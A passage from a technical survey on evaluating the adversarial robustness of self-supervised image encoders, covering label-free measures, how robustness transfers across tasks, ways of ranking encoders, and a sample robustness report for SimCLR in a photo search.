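An attack prepared on a public encoder becomes less effective as the developer retrains more of the network. For a classifier built on DINOv2, accuracy under such an attack was 0.2% with the encoder frozen, 10.4% with small adapters and 92.4% after retraining all the weights. The 92.4% doesn't show that the retrained encoder is robust, because an attacker who obtained the new weights could prepare a new attack. Attacks also transferred inconsistently between encoders, even within the same family, so a label-free score calculated with an attack on one encoder is not a reliable guide to another's robustness.

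### Does robustness on one task predict robustness on others?

Developers could use robustness on a standard labelled task instead of label-free measures. In the widest test of this approach, Çağatan and colleagues measured how much performance each of eight encoders lost under attack, first on ImageNet and then on other tasks.

With a frozen encoder and a linear probe, the percentage of accuracy lost under attack on ImageNet was a good guide to the percentage lost on other classification datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This is higher than the 0.74 calculated earlier from the same study for the accuracy left under attack.

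When developers fine-tune the whole network, the correlation with ImageNet depends on the type of attack. It fell to 0.12 for perturbations designed separately for each image but remained at 0.88 for universal perturbations, where the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can change how an encoder responds to image-specific attacks but leaves weaknesses to universal ones largely in place. All the label-free measures in the 2022 benchmark use image-specific perturbations, so they test the kind of weakness that is less likely to persist after fine-tuning.

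Robustness on ImageNet is a much weaker predictor of robustness on tasks other than classification. The encoders Barlow Twins and VICReg had almost the same ImageNet accuracy under attack (36.5% and 37.0%). But when each served as the frozen base of a system that detects people, Barlow Twins scored 21.9 under attack and VICReg only 14.0. For segmentation on PASCAL VOC, all eight encoders lost between 73% and 78% of their performance. The rank correlation between scores under attack on ImageNet and on this segmentation task is 0.31, newly calculated from the published figures. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation component, so differences between the encoders matter less.

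These comparisons rest on averages over many attacks of very different strength. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy list 18 attacks on individual images and 16 universal ones in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. Every encoder kept at most 1.5% accuracy on ImageNet under the stronger of two 20-step PGD attacks, but more than 66% under an attack that changes a single pixel. The averages therefore reflect performance against moderate attacks more than against the strongest ones, and Huang and colleagues found that an encoder's results under a weak attack may not predict its results under a stronger one.

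### Direction and size of the displacement

Çağatan and colleagues also examined whether the encoder or the head was responsible for the lost accuracy. Let f be the clean representation and l the list of class scores that the head calculates from it, with f̂ and l̂ their values under attack. They used two ratios:

direction ratio = average of [1 − cos(l, l̂)] / average of [1 − cos(f, f̂)]

magnitude ratio = average of |l − l̂| / average of |f − f̂|

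A high direction ratio means the attack turns the class scores more than it turns the representation. A high magnitude ratio means the head converts a given displacement into a large change in the scores. On CIFAR-10, the SwAV encoder had a direction ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%.

The main paper attributes most of the vulnerability to direction, citing R² values (the share of the variation between encoders that a fitted formula accounts for) between 0.56 and 0.85 for frozen encoders. But the supplement shows that these values come from formulas that use both the direction and magnitude ratios. When R² is recalculated from the published ratios, direction alone gives about 0.50 on CIFAR-10, 0.41 on CIFAR-100 and 0.30 on ImageNet. Magnitude alone gives about 0.74 on CIFAR-100. With only eight encoders, a formula using two quantities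 unrelated to vulnerability would reach an R² of about 0.29 on average by chance, so the evidence for either ratio is modest. For fine-tuned encoders, the R² for both ratios together was 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on CIFAR-100.

Neither ratio can replace a label-free measure. Both need a head, and both divide by the movement of the representation, so an encoder can get a high ratio because its representation barely moved. The magnitude ratio also depends on scale. Dividing every representation by 100 and multiplying the head's weights by 100 leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the ratio 100 times larger. Çağatan and colleagues calculated both ratios only for a one-step attack and warn that longer attacks might exploit the encoder differently.

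## Choosing measures and reporting the result

No label-free measure covers every kind of failure, so the choice has to start from the application. A developer can work through six steps:

1. Name the failure that matters, and list what an attacker can access.
2. Pick the measure that describes that failure.
3. Calculate it with the application's own distance, on images like the application's own.
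4. Check that the attack is strong enough and the sample large enough.
5. If a head is known, test the encoder with that head.
6. Report all the scores, alongside accuracy on clean images.

Choosing the measure before calculating any scores also stops the developer from picking the one on which a favoured encoder happens to win.

### The failure and the attacker

A system's measured robustness can depend on which parts of it the attacker can access. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked a detector that removes unsafe images from the LAION-5B dataset. The detector is a small classifier on top of a public CLIP encoder, and it normally recognises 99.6% of unsafe images. It recognised 28.2% when the attack used only the encoder, with a budget of 8/255, and none when the attack also used the classifier.

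The direction of the error matters too. Someone who wants to get unsafe images into a dataset has to make them look safe, and has little reason to make safe images look unsafe. When Croce and colleagues combined the detector with a more robust encoder, it recognised 91.0% of unsafe images under attack but only 9.3% of safe ones. That could be acceptable for filtering a dataset, but not for a service that blocks users' photographs.

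Lei and colleagues describe the attacker's goals separately from the defender's capabilities, which is a useful way to record these assumptions.

### Measures for common uses

The last column of the table shows whether experiments support each match or whether it follows only from how the measure is defined.

| Use | What to measure | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image search and duplicate matching | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, then breakaway risk | They show whether the original is still the top result and, if not, how many images come before it | Definition |
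| Public encoder behind a private classifier | Relative quantile and overlap risk, plus a direct impersonation test | The attacker can only steer the representation towards a chosen image | Evidence for the direct test, definition for the label-free scores |
| Known classifier | Accuracy under an attack on the full system, with label-free scores as a supplement | The attacker can aim at the decision boundary | Evidence |
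| Ordinary edits | Spread of the representations under those edits | Nobody is choosing a harmful direction | Evidence for comparing edits, definition for comparing encoders |
| Need for a guarantee | A certificate | An attack can miss the worst perturbation | Definition, backed by mathematical proof |

Image search fails when a perturbed image's nearest neighbour is no longer the original, so measuring this needs no further justification if the test uses the real distance and collection. Duplicate matching can also fail by matching a perturbed image to an unrelated one. Neither measure in the table is designed to test this, so a developer worried about false matches should add the relative quantile. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) tests both failures, with attacks that push matching pairs apart and pull unrelated pairs together.

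Croce and colleagues show that a more stable encoder can protect a search-based system. They classified each image by its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled images, then altered unsafe images to bring them closer to safe ones. The attack didn't use the labelled collection. With ordinary CLIP, it reduced the share of unsafe images classified correctly from 91.6% to 4.2%. With a version fine-tuned to keep attacked representations near the originals, the share fell from 92.2% to 75.0%. They didn't calculate nearest-neighbour accuracy or breakaway risk, so the result supports stability in general but not those two scores.

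For a private classifier, developers should base their decision on the direct test, because the targeted measures predicted impersonation poorly in the 2022 benchmark. A developer who doesn't yet have the classifier can train a linear probe on a few relevant classes and attack the encoder without using the probe.

When the classifier is known, the attack must include the head, as the DeACL results showed. AutoAttack is a common choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. One of them, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients.

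A developer should test every candidate encoder with every ordinary edit that the application will encounter. Model family and size don't reliably predict stability. Liu and colleagues found that the larger of two CLIP transformers was less stable, whereas the larger of two DINOv2 encoders was more stable.

A smoothing certificate helps only if the application runs the smoothed encoder. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system that runs the smoothed encoder and uses the resulting limit on how far the embedding can move to certify the predicted class.

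### The application's distance and data

If a photo search ranks results by cosine similarity, both the attack and the score should use cosine similarity. The test collection should also be about as large as the real one. Suppose each other image has the same probability p of lying closer to an attacked image than its original does. With N other images, the share of attacked images that keep their original as the nearest neighbour is about

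(1 − p)ᴺ

SimCLR's breakaway risk is 0.039%, so p = 0.00039. The formula gives 68% for a collection of 1,000 images, but only 2% for 10,000. An encoder that is tolerable for a family album could therefore be useless for a photo agency. The calculation assumes that all attacked images face the same risk, so it doesn't replace a test.

Clean performance also depends on the task. Croce and colleagues tested encoders on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people judged which of two images looked more like a third. Adversarial fine-tuning raised one CLIP encoder's agreement with people from 87.2% to 90.6% on clean images, and from zero to 74.3% under attack. But the fine-tuned CLIP encoders lost accuracy on ordinary classification. A developer building an image search who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would have concluded that fine-tuning made the encoder worse, even though it improved the similarity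 judgments the application needs.

### Checking the attack and the sample

The checklist for attack settings applies here, but correct settings don't help if the software is faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests 102 attacks on nine networks. It scores each attack's "optimality", which is 100% if the attack matches the best result from any of the attacks at every budget. On CIFAR-10, the same attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The paper attributes gaps like this to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

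Cinà and colleagues tested classifiers, but an attack on representations uses much of the same code, so a robustness report should name the library and version. They also recorded the best perturbation found during each search rather than the last one, and set the same computation limit for every attack. They prefer a curve of results across many budgets to a single figure, because an attack can do well at one budget and poorly at another.

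Croce and colleagues published checks that others can copy. Their attack reduced robustness to zero when the budget was large enough, extra steps made little difference, and Square Attack did no more damage than their main attack.

When a developer has too many candidate encoders to run long attacks on all of them, they can run those attacks only on the encoders with the highest drift. Huang and colleagues compared this with choosing the encoders that survived the short attack best, in 70 combinations of attack length, testing capacity and definition of fragility. Choosing by drift found more of the fragile encoders in all 70, and choosing by survival did worse than random selection in 54. The developer should then use only the long-attack results to choose between the finalists.

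Sample size affects both the confidence interval and how well a developer can measure the worst cases. An average or median can hide the images that are easiest to attack, which an attacker may be free to choose. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) raises this objection to average accuracy under attack and recommends searching for the worst cases. It treats a failure as more severe if a smaller perturbation causes it. With 1,000 attacked images, a developer can at least report the score that the worst 5% fall below, based on 50 images. With 100 images, that score would be based on only five.

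### Testing with a head

The label-free score and the head's performance should come from the same perturbed images, so that a difference between them can't be due to different samples. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) does this for chest X-rays, reporting the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings alongside a disease classifier's performance on both sets of images.

Testing with one head isn't enough for an encoder that will serve several applications. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests CLIP-type encoders on several tasks under a single protocol. Its test images include pictures with misleading text, which can confuse an encoder without any adversarial perturbation. If the head is linear, the margin bound shows which images no attack within the measured reach could make it misclassify, provided that the search found the longest displacement.

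### Choosing between PixPro, SimCLR and AMDIM

Suppose a developer has to choose one of these three encoders before knowing the application. The table gives their ranks among the seven encoders in the 2022 benchmark by the five-step universal quantile and the 50-step relative quantile.

| Encoder | Universal quantile | Relative quantile | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
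| PixPro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| SimCLR | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.50 |
| AMDIM | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3.75 |

PixPro has the best average. But if the developer expects to build a photo search and counts breakaway risk twice, SimCLR wins. In fact, SimCLR moves ahead as soon as breakaway risk counts for more than 1⅓ times as much as each other measure. Other reasonable choices also change the result:

| Method | PixPro | SimCLR | AMDIM | Winner |
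|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four measures, equal weights | 2.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 | PixPro |
| Breakaway risk counted twice | 2.60 | 2.20 | 4.40 | SimCLR |
| Relative quantile and overlap risk share one vote | 2.33 | 2.17 | 4.67 | SimCLR |
| Universal quantile taken after ten steps | 2.25 | 3.50 | 3.00 | PixPro |
| Only these three encoders ranked | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.00 | PixPro |
| Only these three ranked, breakaway risk counted twice | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.20 | PixPro |

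The relative quantile and overlap risk share a vote because they rank the seven encoders almost alike. Equal weights for all four measures would count nearly the same ranking twice. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for engineering models, reduces the weights of redundant metrics for the same reason.

The last two rows show that including encoders the developer isn't considering can change which encoder wins. On breakaway risk, ResNet50 and SimSiam rank between SimCLR and PixPro, so SimCLR and PixPro are three places apart. Without the other encoders, they are only one place apart, and doubling the weight on breakaway risk is no longer enough for SimCLR to win.

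A developer who knows the application can ignore the averages, though none of the three encoders is safe for either a photo search or a private classifier. For a photo search, SimCLR has the lowest breakaway risk and the highest linear-probe accuracy (67.2%, against 62.3% for AMDIM and 58.0% for PixPro). For a private classifier, AMDIM has the best targeted scores, but PixPro does better in the direct test, with an impersonation rate of 86.7% after 50 steps against 91.0% for AMDIM.

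### A combined score or a profile

A combined score lets people rank encoders and choose one, which a list of separate scores may not. It can also suit a system that might face any kind of attack. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) made this argument and proposed a single robustness score for ranking systems, the plain average over several attacks.

Averaging the raw scores would be a poor choice for encoders. PixPro and SimCLR differ by 6 percentage points on overlap risk but only 0.15 on breakaway risk, so breakaway risk would hardly count, even though PixPro's is almost five times SimCLR's. Average ranks avoid this problem and are harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given language model first. The median was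 13 tasks when the benchmark averaged raw scores and 22 when it used the mean win rate, which gives the same order as average rank when there are no ties.

A model's average rank depends on which other models are in the comparison. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and length of output. Adding one more model reversed the order of two existing ones in 44 of 57 subjects.

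Comparing models two at a time avoids this. PixPro beats SimCLR on three of the four measures, whatever other encoders are in the table. But AMDIM ties with both PixPro and SimCLR, winning two measures against each, so this method doesn't give a full ranking here. The results can also form a circle, as Gordienko and colleagues found in 51 of the 57 subjects. In one subject, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

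Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, shows that no method can avoid all these problems for every possible set of rankings. With at least three encoders and two measures, no way of combining rankings can always do all of the following:

- produce a complete order without circles
- put one encoder above another when every measure does
- make the order of two encoders depend only on how the measures rank those two
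- prevent a single measure from always deciding the result

*Beyond Arrow* also shows that the conflict can disappear when the rankings have enough structure, so some benchmarks can have a well-behaved overall ranking. The developer would have to check for that structure first.

A profile that lists all the scores side by side is a better default than a single combined score, because readers with different applications can apply their own priorities. People who rank encoders can still add a combined score if they fix the weights in advance, publish them, and state how much the weights could change before a different encoder ranks first.

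### When no weights are needed

One encoder dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It then has the better average rank under any positive weights, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights to compare the two. The encoders that no other encoder dominates form the Pareto front. *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026) uses dominance to compare models that outline bones in medical scans.

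On the four measures in the worked example, SimCLR dominates ResNet50, Nonsem and MoCo v2. The Pareto front consists of PixPro, SimCLR, AMDIM and SimSiam. A developer who cares only about these measures can discard the three dominated encoders without deciding how to weight the measures, but still has to choose among the remaining four.

Adding a measure can return a dominated encoder to the Pareto front. If a developer adds clean accuracy, ResNet50 returns because its 74.1% is the highest of the seven encoders. MoCo v2 also returns, but only because its accuracy is 67.4% and SimCLR's is 67.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer should treat such small differences as ties.

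The same happens with the three adversarially trained versions of MoCo v2. The loss-based version dominates the other two on the label-free measures, but it no longer does when clean accuracy is included.

Dominance can't identify a useless encoder, since a collapsed encoder scores perfectly on breakaway and overlap risk. *PhysicsBench* removes degenerate models before ranking the rest. Requiring a minimum clean accuracy on the intended task could similarly filter out useless encoders.

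### What to report

Petrov and Kwiatkowska recommend that anyone who proposes a new encoder, supervised or not, report its label-free robustness along with its ordinary and low-pass linear-probe accuracy. Low-pass accuracy is measured on images whose fine detail has been filtered out, to show how much the encoder relies on that detail. AMDIM's accuracy falls from 62.3% to 52.7% on these images, while the adversarially trained versions of MoCo v2 lose only about two points.

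The sample report below applies the six steps to SimCLR as the encoder for a photo search, using the published results from 2022.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | A slightly altered photograph no longer finds its original |
| Encoder and attacker | SimCLR (version 2, ResNet50 size), frozen. The attacker can download it and change each colour value by up to 0.05 |
| Data and distance | 1,000 attacked PASS images, each compared with about 1.44 million others by straight-line distance |
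| Attack | Untargeted PGD, 25 steps of 0.001 from a random start |
| Main result | Nearest-neighbour accuracy 0.1% (95% interval: almost zero to 0.6%) |
| Severity | Breakaway risk 0.039%, or about 560 closer images on average (no interval available) |
| Other label-free scores | Universal quantile 43.65% after 5 steps and 99.9% after 50. Relative quantile 36.38% after 50. Overlap risk 45.6% (± 3.1 points) and median margin 1.23% after 10 |
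| Clean accuracy | 67.2% with a linear probe, 59.7% low-pass |
| Test with a head | Cat and dog impersonation rate 40.0% after 3 steps, 88.6% after 50 |
| Checks | Attack too short: values can move 0.025, but crossing the budget takes 0.10. No gradient-free attack |
| Decision | Unsuitable if users may alter photographs to avoid a match. Even this short attack defeats the search |
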